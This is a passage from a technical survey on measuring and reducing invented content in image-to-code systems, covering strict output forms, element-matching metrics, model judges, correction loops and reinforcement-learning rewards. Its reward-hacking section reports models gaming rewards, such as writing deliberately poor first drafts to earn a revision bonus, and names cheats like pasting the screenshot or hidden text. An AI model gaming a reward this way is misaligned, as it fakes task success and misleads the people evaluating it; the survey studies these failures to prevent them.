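Strict formats let a program check the output, but they can also force a model to invent content. Suppose a layout plan has a required field for the type of footer, and the permitted values are "newsletter", "links" and "legal notice". Every permitted value is wrong for a page without a footer. If the model picks "newsletter", the coding step will add a newsletter box.

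*SO-Bench* (2025), which tests how well models extract structured data from images, includes a prompt that specifies what to write when a required field's value is missing or impossible to extract. The model should use the format's default value if there is one, and otherwise the first option on a list. For free text, it should write a placeholder made of # characters. It may write null, the empty value, only where the format allows it. A later program can easily detect the # characters, but it can't tell whether the first option on a list is a real answer or a substitute for a missing one.

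Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, measured the effect of the answer format with text inputs. In one test, 13 models received a social media post with its like and reply counts, but not the text of the replies, and had to describe the public reaction. They answered in prose, in a form that allowed "insufficient evidence" or null, or in a form with only required fields. The table shows the share of answers that contained an invented reaction, mostly from 40 trials each.

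| | Prose | Form with a way out | Form without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

The option to answer "insufficient evidence" solved the problem completely for GPT-5.5, but most of the open-weight models almost never used it. Haiku scored 0% in the last column because it refused the form and wrote prose every time, not because it completed the form honestly. Opus did the same in 39 of 53 trials. A program that needs a completed form would treat those answers as errors.

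The type of field also affects how often a model guesses. In a second test, GPT-5.5 had to fill in a form about a customer's phone call without a transcript. It invented a value for the customer's mood in all 20 trials, because the form offered only a fixed list. It never invented a quotation for the free-text field, where it could write that none was available. Every fixed list should therefore include an option for missing evidence. A warning in the prompt may not be enough, since telling GPT-5.5 not to infer people's feelings had no effect when the form lacked such an option, though this part of the study had only ten trials per model.

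An image-to-code form needs separate options for "absent" and "unreadable" elements. For a footer, "absent" should mean that the picture shows none, and the coding step should then write none. "Unreadable" should mean that there is a footer but the model can't make out its content, in which case the program can send an enlarged crop. Usman did not use images, so a developer should test the form on pages with and without each element. A model could avoid inventing anything by marking every element as absent, but it would then omit the whole page.

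Developers can score such forms with a rule from *EviBench* (2026), a test of product understanding with missing or conflicting evidence. It counts an output as a hallucination if the model fills a field it should have left empty, gives a wrong value, or cites a source that was not in the input. The hallucination rate covers only outputs in the required format, and the benchmark reports the share of those outputs separately. Developers need both figures. If 40 of 100 layout plans break the format and 6 of the other 60 contain invented values, the hallucination rate is 10%, but only 54 pages have a usable plan.

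## Checking the rendered result against the picture

A well-formed plan can still produce a page with extra elements, so the finished output needs its own check. In the usual method, a round-trip comparison, a program runs the generated code, captures what it draws, and compares that with the original picture. Zhang and colleagues distinguish two goals in image-to-code. The rendered output should match the picture, and the running code should behave as the picture implies. A round trip tests only the first goal, so it can't detect a button that does the wrong thing or code that has no visible effect.

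To find unsupported content and omissions, the program compares the two images element by element:

1. Render the code at the same width as the picture.
2. List the visible elements on each side, with their text and position.
3. Pair each element in the picture with at most one generated element, choosing the pairs that agree best overall in text and position.
4. Drop any pair whose agreement falls below a threshold.
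5. Count what is left over. A generated element without a partner is unsupported, and an element of the picture without a partner is an omission.

Two scores follow from these counts:

element precision = matched elements ÷ generated elements

element recall = matched elements ÷ elements in the picture

Suppose a screenshot has 12 elements and the generated page has 13, 10 of which match the screenshot. Precision is 10 ÷ 13 ≈ 0.77 and recall is 10 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.83. The page has three unsupported elements and omits two from the screenshot.

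The limit of one partner per element matters on pages with repeated labels. If the screenshot has three "Buy" buttons and the rendered page has four, one button stays unmatched, and the program uses position to pair the others. But an invented banner at the top of the page pushes everything below it down, so a program that compares absolute coordinates may reject many correct pairs. Comparing the order of the elements, or their position within a section, avoids this.

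### How the matching threshold changes the count

The counts depend on how similar two texts have to be. One simple measure of similarity is 1 minus the number of single-character edits divided by the length of the longer text. In the example above, suppose that eight elements match exactly and that the model changed three others:

- "$19.99" became "$79.99" (similarity 0.83);
- "Contact us" became "Contact" (0.70);
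- "Log in" became "Sign in" (0.57).

The model also left out a copyright line and added a newsletter box and a "Follow us" link. The same page then gives four different results:

| Lowest similarity accepted | Matches | Precision | Recall | Unsupported | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 5 | 4 |

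A changed label that misses the threshold counts twice, once as unsupported and once as an omission. No threshold treats all three changes sensibly. At 0.6, the wrong price counts as a match, while the harmless "Sign in" counts as unsupported. Pairing elements at a low threshold and then comparing the text within each pair exactly works better. This describes the page accurately: eight correct elements, three altered, two unsupported and one omitted. Anyone who publishes precision and recall should also state the threshold.

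Mistakes in the element lists also distort the result. A browser can list the text and coordinates of everything on the generated page, but the picture usually has to go through text recognition or an object detector. If the detector finds only 95 of 100 elements in the picture, a perfect copy appears to have five unsupported elements. Running the same detector on a screenshot of the generated page makes the comparison fairer, because the detector tends to miss the same things in both images. But it may also miss a small invented element, so the browser's list is still useful as a second source.

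### Whole-image similarity and block matching

A single similarity score for the whole image is easier to compute, but it can miss a small invented element. On a page of 1,200 by 3,000 pixels, a "Follow us" link of 100 by 20 pixels covers 0.06% of the area. Even if all its pixels were completely wrong, the average pixel error would hardly change, whereas moving a paragraph by a few pixels could raise that error much more. CLIP can miss the link too, because common versions first shrink each image to 224 by 224 pixels. If the whole page is squeezed into that square, the link is less than two pixels high.

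The Design2Code benchmark therefore adds a comparison of text blocks. It pairs the blocks of the two pages by their text and computes:

block match = area of the matched blocks ÷ area of all blocks, counting both pages

Its text, position and colour scores cover only the matched blocks, so an invented block does not lower them. Its CLIP score doesn't detect invented text either, because the program paints over the text first. Block match does fall when a block is invented, but it weights each block by size. If the matched blocks cover 300,000 pixels on each page, the invented link lowers block match only from 100% to 99.7%. The same link would lower element precision by several points on a page with a dozen elements. Block match is a good measure of how much of a page is right, but a tester who cares about small inventions should also count the unmatched blocks.

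WebRenderBench, a 2025 benchmark of real web pages, compares the layout and style of elements in the rendered pages. Its layout scores cover the relative positions of corresponding elements and the number of elements in aligned groups, and its style score covers properties such as colour and font. The group counts are the most relevant here, since adding a fourth card to a row of three changes the count even if the card is small. The style score can reveal a card that has the right text but the wrong appearance.

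By late 2026, some researchers considered Design2Code too easy to separate strong systems. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that its pages are mostly standard grid templates, which current models and even small fine-tuned ones reproduce with high accuracy. They tested their own system on 100 designs that were more irregular, including magazine layouts and posters. They had a reason to prefer hard cases because they wanted room to show an improvement. A high average on Design2Code doesn't guarantee that small details are right. The resized cards and text that misled models in the pattern-completion test came from Design2Code pages.

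Yang and colleagues also measured precision and recall on edges, the sharp changes in brightness that outline letters and shapes. This requires no list of elements. Without the added visual tools the study tested, GPT-5.5 had an edge precision of 0.546 and a recall of 0.534 on the web designs. Precision and recall were also nearly equal for each of the other three models. Misplaced text probably explains much of this similarity, because an outline in the wrong place lowers both scores. Edge scores therefore measure alignment better than they detect invented content.

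### Checks that need reference code

A benchmark may have the code that produced each picture, but a deployed system normally has only the picture. This limits which checks it can run:

| Check | What it needs besides the generated code |
|---|---|
| Code similarity, such as CodeBLEU | Reference code |
| Exact comparison of chart values | Reference code or the original data |
| WebRenderBench's layout and style scores | A reference page that a browser can load |
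| Element or block matching | The picture; reference code makes the element list more exact |
| Pixel, edge or CLIP similarity | The picture |
| Scoring by a model judge | The picture |

Different programs can draw the same picture, so a correct answer may score poorly on similarity to the reference code. The reference may also contain hidden elements, which a tester has to exclude, or the model will be penalized for omitting elements that are not visible in the picture.

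Requiring reference code also limits which pictures can be used, because most charts, scans and diagrams come without any. In *Vision2Code*, Periasami, Wang and Dhingra (2026) compared ten image-to-code benchmarks, including their own, and found that all except Omni-I2C could be scored at least partly without reference code.

### Vision2Code's rubrics and caps

Vision2Code, released in May 2026, evaluates generated code using only the pictures. It has 539 test images from 15 existing datasets, covering charts, geometry, graphs, scientific diagrams, documents and 3D scenes. A model writes Python code to redraw each image, and a program runs the code and saves the result at the original size. If the code produces no valid image, the score is 0. Otherwise, a VLM judge compares the two images.

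The judge follows a separate rubric for each dataset, with four categories scored from 0 to 5. For question-answering charts, the categories and weights are numeric information (0.30), structure and layout (0.30), text and labels (0.25), and cleanliness and completeness (0.15). For circuits, the connections between components have the largest weight. A program outside the model then computes the weighted average:

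raw score = Σ (category weight × category score)

An average can hide a severe error. If a redrawn chart gets 1.5 for numeric information and 5 for everything else, its raw score is 3.95, which suggests a good copy even though its numbers are mostly wrong. Vision2Code therefore treats the first two categories of each rubric as critical. Under the strict rules for charts, a score of 1.5 or less in either category caps the total at 2.5. Another rule limits near-perfect totals to 4.5 if a critical category has a visible flaw. Some datasets have their own caps, such as 2.5 for a circuit with the wrong connections and 2.0 for a 3D scene with the wrong spatial relations.

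One of the rules has almost no effect. It caps a chart's overall score at 3.5 if both critical categories score 2.5 or less. But the weighted average can't exceed 3.5 then anyway, even if the other two categories score 5. By the same arithmetic, the cap can lower a score in only one of the 15 datasets, a set of Matplotlib examples, and only slightly.

The rubrics also have no separate category for invented content. If a judge treats an extra label as a cleanliness problem and gives that category 0, an otherwise perfect chart still scores 4.25. To track invented content, a developer can add a category for it, with its own cap, or count elements separately.

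### Agreement with people

To test the scores, Periasami and colleagues had four people rate 180 pairs of original and redrawn images. The raters didn't know which model had produced each redrawn image. The table shows how closely each automatic measure followed the average human rating. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean none.

| Measure | Correlation with people |
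|---|---|
| SSIM (structural similarity) | −0.05 |
| PSNR (pixel error) | 0.06 |
| CLIP | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-VL image embeddings | 0.63 |
| DreamSim (learned visual similarity) | 0.69 |
| Judge with one general rubric | 0.79 and 0.81 |
| Judge with rubrics for each dataset | 0.84 and 0.85 |

The two values in the last rows are for Qwen3.5-122B and Kimi-K2.6, which judged every output independently. Individual raters had correlations of 0.75 to 0.88 with one another. The judges' correlations were therefore fairly close to a human rater's, although an average of four ratings is easier to match than one person's rating. The near-zero values for SSIM and PSNR might be higher for a single kind of picture, because the sample mixed line drawings, dense documents and 3D scenes, and pixel measures depend heavily on how much of an image is blank.

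Score caps account for roughly 40% of the tailored rubrics' advantage over the general rubric, which had none. Removing them lowered the correlation from 0.836 to 0.817 for Qwen and from 0.849 to 0.832 for Kimi. When the researchers compared ranks instead of scores, the tailored rubric without caps did worse than the general one for Qwen (0.794 against 0.817) and slightly better for Kimi. Changing the category weights made little difference. For a developer with limited time, deciding which errors should cap the score is therefore a good first step.

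The two judges ranked all nine tested models in the same order, with GPT-5.4 first. Their scores for individual outputs had a correlation of 0.936, but this overstates how closely they agreed. Only about 4,350 of the 4,845 outputs produced an image, and the rest received an automatic 0 from both judges, which raises the correlation.

### Planted errors

Periasami and colleagues also tested whether the judges detect small mistakes. They took 71 redrawn images that both judges had scored at 4.5 or higher and changed the code of each to introduce one error. The score of the relevant category fell in 65 cases for Qwen, by an average of 2.36 points, and in 68 cases for Kimi, by an average of 2.02 points. Both judges did worst on geometry, where they missed errors such as a shortened side and a deleted right-angle mark. Qwen also missed a missing chart bar, a changed chemical bond and a gap in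 a circuit, and Kimi missed a changed number on a graph.

Detection rates would probably be lower in ordinary use than the 92% and 96% reported here. Each image was almost perfect before the change, so few other faults could obscure the planted error. Any drop in score also counted as a detection, and images chosen for their high scores tend to score slightly lower the second time, even if unaltered. The average drop was large enough to show that most detections were real, but a few of those based on small drops may not be.

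The test did not measure false alarms either. The misses the paper describes involve missing or changed details, so they don't show how well the judges notice additions. A more complete test would give the judge unaltered copies alongside the altered ones and include images with an added element as a separate group.

### Selecting training pairs with the scores

Vision2Code's scores can also select training data for pictures that have no reference code. Periasami and colleagues had a model redraw a picture, then gave it the rendered result and asked it to redraw that. The judge scored both steps:

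- R1 compares the original picture with the first rendering.
- R2 compares the first rendering with the second.

Each training pair consists of the first rendering and the code that produced it, so the two match apart from anything the code draws out of sight. If the model added a legend that the original lacked, the legend is in both the rendering and the code, so the pair doesn't teach the model to invent one. R1 is still useful because it favours renderings that resemble real pictures. R2 can't replace it, since a model could reproduce its own invented legend perfectly.

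The researchers fine-tuned two models, comparing selections of the same size for each model: 1,271 training pairs for Qwen3.5-9B and 110 for Phi-4 Multimodal. The table gives the benchmark scores out of 5.

| Training pairs | Qwen3.5-9B | Phi-4 Multimodal |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.597 | 0.576 |
| Any scored pair | 1.723 | 0.410 |
| R1 below 4 | 1.696 | 0.635 |
| R1 of at least 4 | 1.857 | 0.630 |
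| R1 of at least 4, R2 no lower than R1 | 1.772 | 0.545 |
| R1 of at least 4, R2 lower than R1 | 1.865 | 0.741 |

The best selection kept pictures that the model redrew well once but could not redraw as well a second time. For Qwen3.5-9B, nearly all the benefit came from requiring a high R1, and the condition on R2 added less than 0.01. The R2 condition seems to matter more for Phi-4, but 110 examples are too few to be sure.

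The same judge selected the pairs and scored the results, so the model could have learned to score well with that judge in particular. Qwen3.5-9B also improved when two other judges scored it, by 0.21 points instead of 0.27. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on the judge that selected the pairs.

### How well model judges find the exact error

A score for the whole image doesn't identify what is wrong with it, so a developer who wants to remove an invented element needs a judge that can locate it. The largest recent test of this ability is a 2026 competition called SHROOM-Visions, in which systems received a photograph, a question and a written answer, and had to mark the characters in the answer that the photograph did not support. In an example from *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), the picture shows three apples and the answer is "There are five apples and a banana". The system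 should mark "five" as a counting error and "a banana" as an invention.

The task differs from judging code in that the answers are prose and the marks cover only what an answer says, so a system can ignore omissions. It still provides good evidence on how reliably a model can find unsupported content when given both the picture and the text.

People often disagree about what to mark as an error. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) collected three annotations for each of 20,000 answers. For randomly chosen model answers, the agreement score implies that two annotators agreed about 70% of the time on whether an answer contained any error, compared with 50% for guessing. Some disputes concerned plausible facts that the picture could not confirm, such as the name of a place. For a web page, a clear rule about what counts as supported by the picture would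 prevent many of these disputes.

*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 27 teams. The best systems reached an average overlap of 0.51, where overlap is the number of characters that both the system and the annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked. This modest average includes full credit for answers that both left unmarked, so a system that marked nothing scored 0.48 on the random Chinese answers, where the best system reached only 0.58.

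The systems often missed errors. On average they left 35% of the answers unmarked, while the annotators left only 19%. So the average system found nothing in at least a fifth of the answers that had a marked error, although some very weak entries contribute to this figure. Inventions, the error type closest to unsupported content, were harder to find than counting errors. For English answers, the systems' average precision and recall were 0.14 and 0.15 on inventions, and 0.32 and 0.34 on counting errors. Labelling may explain part of the difference, because it is often unclear whether an answer invents an object or misdescribes one.

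False alarms were also frequent. Mickus and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal signals. On random answers, it flagged 67% of the words and word fragments that annotators had marked, but only 18% of its flags matched the annotators' marks. They also had Gemma 3 judge whole answers, and it raised many false alarms and missed many errors.

Combining several judges reduces false alarms more than it reduces misses. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues, 2026) used a committee of five VLM judges, which came first in three of the four languages. The first three columns below come from that paper, and the last gives the share of all the annotators' marks in each row, calculated from the other columns.

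| Judges that flagged a character | Characters | Average number of annotators who marked it (of 3) | Share of all human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 633,649 | 0.11 | 45% |
| 1 | 86,999 | 0.45 | 26% |
| 2 | 19,838 | 0.74 | 10% |
| 3 | 9,171 | 1.21 | 7% |
| 4 | 5,968 | 1.54 | 6% |
| 5 | 5,260 | 2.07 | 7% |

A flag from all five judges is strong evidence of an error. At least 55% of the characters flagged by only one judge had not been marked by any annotator. A lack of flags is weak evidence that an answer is correct, because 45% of the human marks fell on characters that no judge had flagged. The committee's rule of at least two votes worked better than requiring three, which lowered the average overlap from 0.49 to 0.46. Ehsan and colleagues warn that the two-vote rule can miss long, fluent inventions. Not every missed character was a serious mistake, because annotators sometimes marked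 only one part of an error or a fact that was merely hard to verify.

A judge that passes a test with planted errors may do worse on a model's own mistakes. In the competition, the leading system in each language did better on errors that people had planted deliberately than on random model answers. In English, for example, the correlation between the winning system's marks and the annotators' was 0.65 on the planted errors and 0.49 on the random answers. Annotators also agreed more about the planted errors, so clearer labels explain part of the difference.

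Most of the entries used open models of moderate size, and stronger judges may do better. In image-to-code, a developer can also give the judge less to do by using a program to compare text, prices and the number of cards, which is more reliable than having a judge read the whole page. The developer can then use the judge for narrow questions about what the program can't match, such as whether a particular region of the screenshot contains an icon. If one judge flags an invented element there, a person or a second model should check before anything is deleted, because deleting a correct element would create an omission.

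## Correcting the output and training on rendered comparisons

When a check finds a difference between the picture and the rendered output, the system can ask the model to correct its code. One round of this correction loop has five steps:

1. A program runs the code and captures the rendering.
2. The model receives the target picture, the rendering and the current code.
3. It names the differences, for example that the third card is too narrow.
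4. It rewrites the code.
5. The program checks that the new code runs, and either keeps it or restores the earlier version.

This loop checks the output against the original picture, which the review in the UML study did not do, so the model can correct a misreading that it detects on the second look.

### Web pages

In *VisRefiner*, Deng, Yao and Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to correct its own web pages. They made about 20,000 training examples from 7,000 clean pages. Each example pairs a faulty page with its correct version. Some faults came from rules that change a colour, shift an element, cut off text or remove a component, and others were real mistakes by an earlier model. A second stage used reinforcement learning on 400 complex pages. The two stages together took 26 hours on eight A100 processors.

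The table shows the average of the five Design2Code measures (block match, text, position, colour and CLIP) before and after one correction round.

| | Design2Code | Design2Code-HARD | 100 held-out pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 85.4 → 84.9 | 76.7 → 77.8 | 87.5 → 86.8 |
| VisRefiner | 88.6 → 89.3 | 85.6 → 86.3 | 92.0 → 92.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.2 → 89.9 | 78.8 → 84.0 | no figure |

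Training raised the first draft's score by 3.2 to 8.9 points, and the correction round added only another 0.5 to 0.7. GPT-4o, with no special training, gained 5.2 points from one correction round on the hard pages, mainly because its block match rose from 56.6 to 72.1. Its first drafts had presumably left out more that could be restored. On ordinary pages, the round made its output slightly worse.

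VisRefiner improved little with more rounds. Its average on the held-out pages was 92.9 after three rounds and 92.6 after five. When Deng and colleagues instead kept the best version of each page produced so far, the average was 93.2 after one round and 94.2 after five.

The difference between the two averages shows how much damage a round does. If the filter picks the version with the highest reported score, the first round gained 93.2 − 92.0 = 1.2 points on the pages it improved and lost 93.2 − 92.5 = 0.7 points on the pages it made worse, both averaged over all pages. New faults cancelled more than half of the gain. For the untrained model, the same calculation gives a gain of 0.2 and a loss of 0.9.

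### Charts

In chart-to-code, a correction round can raise the average score just by repairing programs that crashed. *MM-ReCoder* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated this effect from real improvement by looking only at charts that rendered both before and after the round. The "low-level" score in the table, from 0 to 100, compares the chart type, layout, text and colours with those of the reference program.

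| | Programs that ran | Low-level score, all charts | Change where both versions ran | Charts improved | Charts made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.8% → 85.5% | 65.1 → 66.6 | −1.03 | 6.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 93.2% → 95.5% | 80.9 → 81.3 | −0.26 | 13.4% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% → 96.7% | 81.8 → 82.9 | +0.85 | 22.4% | 12.0% |
| MM-ReCoder | 92.5% → 96.5% | 83.5 → 84.8 | +0.30 | 7.3% | 4.5% |

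Both Qwen3 models appeared to improve, but they made working charts slightly worse on average. MM-ReCoder, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, improved working charts a little and made the fewest worse. GPT-4o gained more but made about one chart in eight worse. MM-ReCoder's gain on working charts shrank to 0.12 in the second round and 0.10 in the third, and the fourth round lowered the score by 0.12.

Teaching the model to correct itself was harder than teaching it to draw charts. When the researchers trained the first draft and the revision together, the model learned to return the same code in 46.9% of cases. This was sensible because its revisions of working charts had been more likely to make them worse than better. The researchers solved the problem by first training only the revision step, with eight different rewrites of one shared draft, and then training both steps together. The two stages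 took 134 hours on 160 H200 processors, including those that ran the judge, or about 21,000 processor-hours. That is roughly a hundred times as many as VisRefiner needed, and on faster hardware.

### Complex pages, vector graphics and 3D objects

Yang and colleagues leave the coding model as it is and give it better ways to look. In their approach, Vision-as-a-Tool (November 2026), the coding model can call a second model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, through five commands:

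- *transcribe* describes the overall structure of the target;
- *grep* locates an element;
- *inspect* reports the details of a region;
- *align* answers whether a region matches a given text;
- *diff* lists the differences between the target and the rendering.

The coding model decides which commands to use and when to stop. The baseline was the same coding agent without the commands. It could still render its work and compare it with the target using its own vision, so the experiment measures what the commands add to an existing correction loop. Each task had 100 cases. For the 3D objects, the table gives the Chamfer distance, which measures how far apart two surfaces are (lower is better).

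| | Web designs, edge F1 | Vector graphics, edge F1 | 3D objects, Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.326 → 0.432 | 0.317 → 0.436 | 0.0339 → 0.0086 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.539 → 0.582 | 0.614 → 0.648 | 0.0094 → 0.0058 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.652 → 0.694 | 0.699 → 0.702 | 0.0157 → 0.0035 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.709 → 0.806 | 0.726 → 0.767 | 0.0056 → 0.0035 |

These gains are per finished run, not per round. Neither version had a fixed number of rounds or tokens, so the one with the commands may have done better partly by using more of them. On the 3D objects, GPT-5.6 Sol with the commands did better than the baseline after the same number of early renderings and kept improving after the baseline had stopped, so the commands themselves and the extra work probably both contribute. Each command requires at least one extra model call.

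Some of the benefit remains without a second model that has better vision. When GPT-6 Astra served as its own visual tool on the vector graphics, its edge F1 rose from 0.831 to 0.855. The five fixed commands also helped more than open questions did. When GPT-5.6 Sol could ask Gemini any question, its Chamfer distance on the 3D objects fell to 0.0070, a drop about 70% as large as the one with the fixed commands.

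GLM-5.2, which can't read images, reached an edge F1 of 0.591 on a random half of the web designs. Its only information about each image came from Gemini's answers, so it couldn't detect any hallucinations in them.

### Omissions are easier to correct than inventions

None of the main scores in these three studies counts invented elements separately. VisRefiner's correction round raised block match on all three test sets, by 0.8 to 2.7 points, but block match rises both when a model removes an invented block and when it restores a missing one. The studies therefore show that the loop can raise similarity, but not how much unsupported content it removes.

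The VisRefiner model is probably better at restoring missing components than at removing ones that shouldn't be there. VisRefiner's rules for making faulty pages remove or replace components, so the correct fix is to put the original back. No rule adds a component for the model to delete, although the real mistakes in the training data may include some added components. In a correction round, the model is prompted to improve layout, alignment, spacing, fonts or colour, but not to remove elements that don't belong.

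One of the two *diff* prompts in Vision-as-a-Tool has a similar gap. For each mismatch, Gemini must give a box in the target and a box in the rendering. The second box can be null if an element is missing from the rendering, but the target box has no null option, so Gemini has no proper way to report an invented element. The other *diff* prompt covers the presence or absence of prominent elements.

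A developer can fix both problems with little effort by adding training pages with an extra button or section to delete and by allowing an empty target box. They can then check whether the loop works by counting the unmatched elements on each side before and after every round.

### Accepting only better revisions

Since a round of correction can make the output worse, a program should be able to reject the result. *ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) built such a rule into training. Its system generates web pages from written requests, not images, so its results apply to image-to-code only by analogy. A language model writes the page, and a VLM scores screenshots of it and suggests changes. Without training, the pages got worse after two or three rounds despite the suggestions.

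Under the rule, the program accepts a revision only if it scores higher than the best version so far. Otherwise the model tries again, up to ten times. If every attempt fails, the program keeps the best version and stops. Adding the rule raised the score on 300 test tasks from 25.84 to 27.88 out of 100. Li and colleagues had first tried penalizing revisions that lowered the score, but the model then revised less often, which avoided the penalty without improving any pages.

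The rule has no minimum margin, and the program doesn't score a page twice. This is a weakness if the judge's scores are noisy. Suppose that ten revisions are as good as the draft and that all eleven scores vary at random in the same way. The draft has only a 1 in 11 chance of scoring highest, so a program that allows ten attempts will accept a revision that is no better about 91% of the time. Requiring a minimum gain helps. In VisRefiner's training, for instance, a revision had to raise CLIP similarity by more than 0.001 to count as an improvement.

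A margin doesn't help with faults that don't affect the score, such as a hidden dialog. It also doesn't stop a revision from passing when one large correction raises the score by more than a small invented detail lowers it. The rule accepts or rejects each revision as a whole, so it may discard a good correction because of an unrelated fault.

### Rewards computed from the rendering

A correction loop adds time to every request. Training can do some of that work in advance, by using the same comparison to teach the model to write better code on its first attempt. Vision2Code does this indirectly, using its scores to select training pairs, while reinforcement learning does it directly by scoring the model's own attempts.

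Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, explain why training on rendered comparisons needs reinforcement learning. Ordinary training adjusts a model by tracing an error back through every calculation that produced it. A model that writes code picks one token at a time, and an error in the rendered picture can't be traced back through those picks. Reinforcement learning needs only a score, and a program can still render the finished code and score it.

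For each picture, their model writes 64 versions of the code. A program renders each one and computes its reward R. It then compares each version with the average of its group:

advantage of version i = Rᵢ − average R of the group

Training makes versions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The reward combines how closely the pixels match, how similar the two pictures look to a vision model, and the length of the code. The length term is:

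length reward = 1 − (max(0, L − L₀ ÷ 2) ÷ L₀)²

Here L is the length of the generated code and L₀ is the length of the reference. Code as long as the reference gets 0.75, and code 1.5 times as long gets 0. This term rewards the model for leaving out code that produces nothing visible in the picture, which a comparison of pixels alone would not detect. However, only code at most half as long as the reference gets the full value of 1, so the term could also encourage the model to omit necessary code if the picture terms were too weak to prevent it.

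For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, already fine-tuned on 1.7 million pairs, this training cut the pixel error from 8.60 to 4.01. The model's code went from an average of about 2,800 tokens longer than the reference to about 250 tokens longer. The training took three days on 32 H100 processors. Without the earlier fine-tuning, the pixel error after the same training was 14.23, because the model rarely wrote code good enough to learn from.

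In ReLook, removing the visual critic after training cut the average time per request from 123 seconds to 18. The model then revised its code up to three times without seeing any screenshots. On the 300 test tasks, it kept about 60% of its improvement over the original Qwen2.5-7B.

### Reward hacking

Reinforcement learning favors any output that raises the reward, even if it isn't faithful to the image. Zhang and colleagues consider this problem, called reward hacking, the central obstacle to training image-to-code models with reinforcement learning.

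Two of the rewards tried during MM-ReCoder's development had clear flaws. The first came only from a program that intercepts the drawing commands and compares the chart type, layout, text and colours with the reference. A chart with labels printed on top of each other got full marks because all the right labels were present. Adding a VLM judge with a weight of 0.1 raised the separate score for overall visual quality from 78.6 to 83.7. The program was still needed, since removing its part of the reward lowered the low-level score from about 84 to 78.2. In the second case, Tang and colleagues added a small bonus for revisions that scored better than the first draft. The model learned to write very poor first drafts, and 87.5% of its charts then scored higher after revision.

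The simplest way to cheat in image-to-code is to paste the screenshot into the page as a picture, which would give a nearly perfect similarity score. Vision-as-a-Tool's instructions forbid this, along with hidden text that fakes a match. During training, a program should enforce such rules, because a model rewarded for a high score may ignore instructions.

### What raised valid renders from 40% to 80%

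A renderability gate gives zero reward to code that doesn't render, so a judge can't reward that code merely for looking plausible. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues report that such a gate raised the share of valid renders from about 40% to 80%, and cite three papers for the claim.

The figures appear in one of the three, *ReLook*, which explains the rise differently. ReLook's gate sets the reward to zero if any of three screenshots, taken over about two seconds, is invalid. This left the model with too few rewards early in training, so Li and colleagues also added an instruction to every prompt to write code that a browser can run. They credit this instruction with the rise.

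Neither explanation is well established. The 40% is from the start of training and the 80% from the end, so the instruction, the gate and the training itself could all have contributed. In a separate experiment, adding the gate to the visual reward raised the quality score from 24.89 to 25.84, but that score doesn't measure how many renders are valid. Developers should probably use both the instruction and the gate, since both need few resources. Neither will reduce unsupported content, because a page with an invented newsletter box still renders without errors.

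### One correction round, scored two ways

In a variation on the page from the earlier examples, the screenshot is 1,200 by 1,500 pixels and shows three menu labels and three cards. The first two cards are 300 by 400 pixels, and the third is 20% wider, at 360 by 400. The first draft gives all three cards the same width, as models tend to do. The revision corrects the third card but adds a 120-by-40-pixel "Learn more" button in the empty space below.

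In the draft, a strip of 60 by 400 pixels is wrong, or 24,000 of 1.8 million. In the revision, only the button's 4,800 pixels are wrong. If similarity is the share of correct pixels, it rises from 98.67% to 99.73%. VisRefiner's reward gives 1 point for any improvement, plus the share of the remaining difference that the revision removes:

reward = 1 + (0.9973 − 0.9867) ÷ (1 − 0.9867) ≈ 1.8

VisRefiner uses CLIP similarity instead of counting pixels, but the formula is the same. A revision that fixes the card without adding the button would get 2.0, so adding the button lowers the reward by a tenth, to 1.8. If half of the sampled revisions fix the card and add the button, while the other half change nothing and get 0, the average is 0.9. Because 1.8 is above that average, training makes both the fix and the button more likely.

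An element-level reward can treat the button more strictly, but the result depends on what counts as a match:

| | Draft | Revision with button | Revision without button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pixels | 98.67% | 99.73% | 100% |
| Element F1, matched by text | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Element F1, matched by text and width | 0.83 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Altered elements | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsupported elements | 0 | 1 | 0 |

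Matching by text alone rejects the button but doesn't detect that the card was too narrow, so the faulty draft gets the same score as a perfect correction. Matching by text and width detects both faults but still accepts the revision, because the narrow card counts twice in the draft and the button counts only once.

 With text matching, the strict acceptance rule would reject even the perfect correction, because a tie doesn't count as an improvement.

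Pairing the elements by text before checking each pair for changes separates the two kinds of fault, so the developer can decide how heavily to penalize each. With equal penalties, the draft and the revision with the button tie, and the strict rule keeps the draft. With a heavier penalty for unsupported elements, the revision scores lower than the draft, and training would discourage adding the button.

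Rejecting the revision also brings back the narrow card. In a correction loop, the program can avoid this because the comparison has already shown that the button is the element with no match. It can keep the new code, name the button in the next request, and accept the result once the button is gone and the card is still wide.

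## What unsupported content does to the finished product

Some faults pass every check and reach users. An extra button may only confuse a visitor to a web page, but an extra name in a transcribed government file can look like evidence about a real person. Few studies count unsupported content separately, and most published failure rates combine it with omissions and other faults.

### Charts that run but show the wrong data

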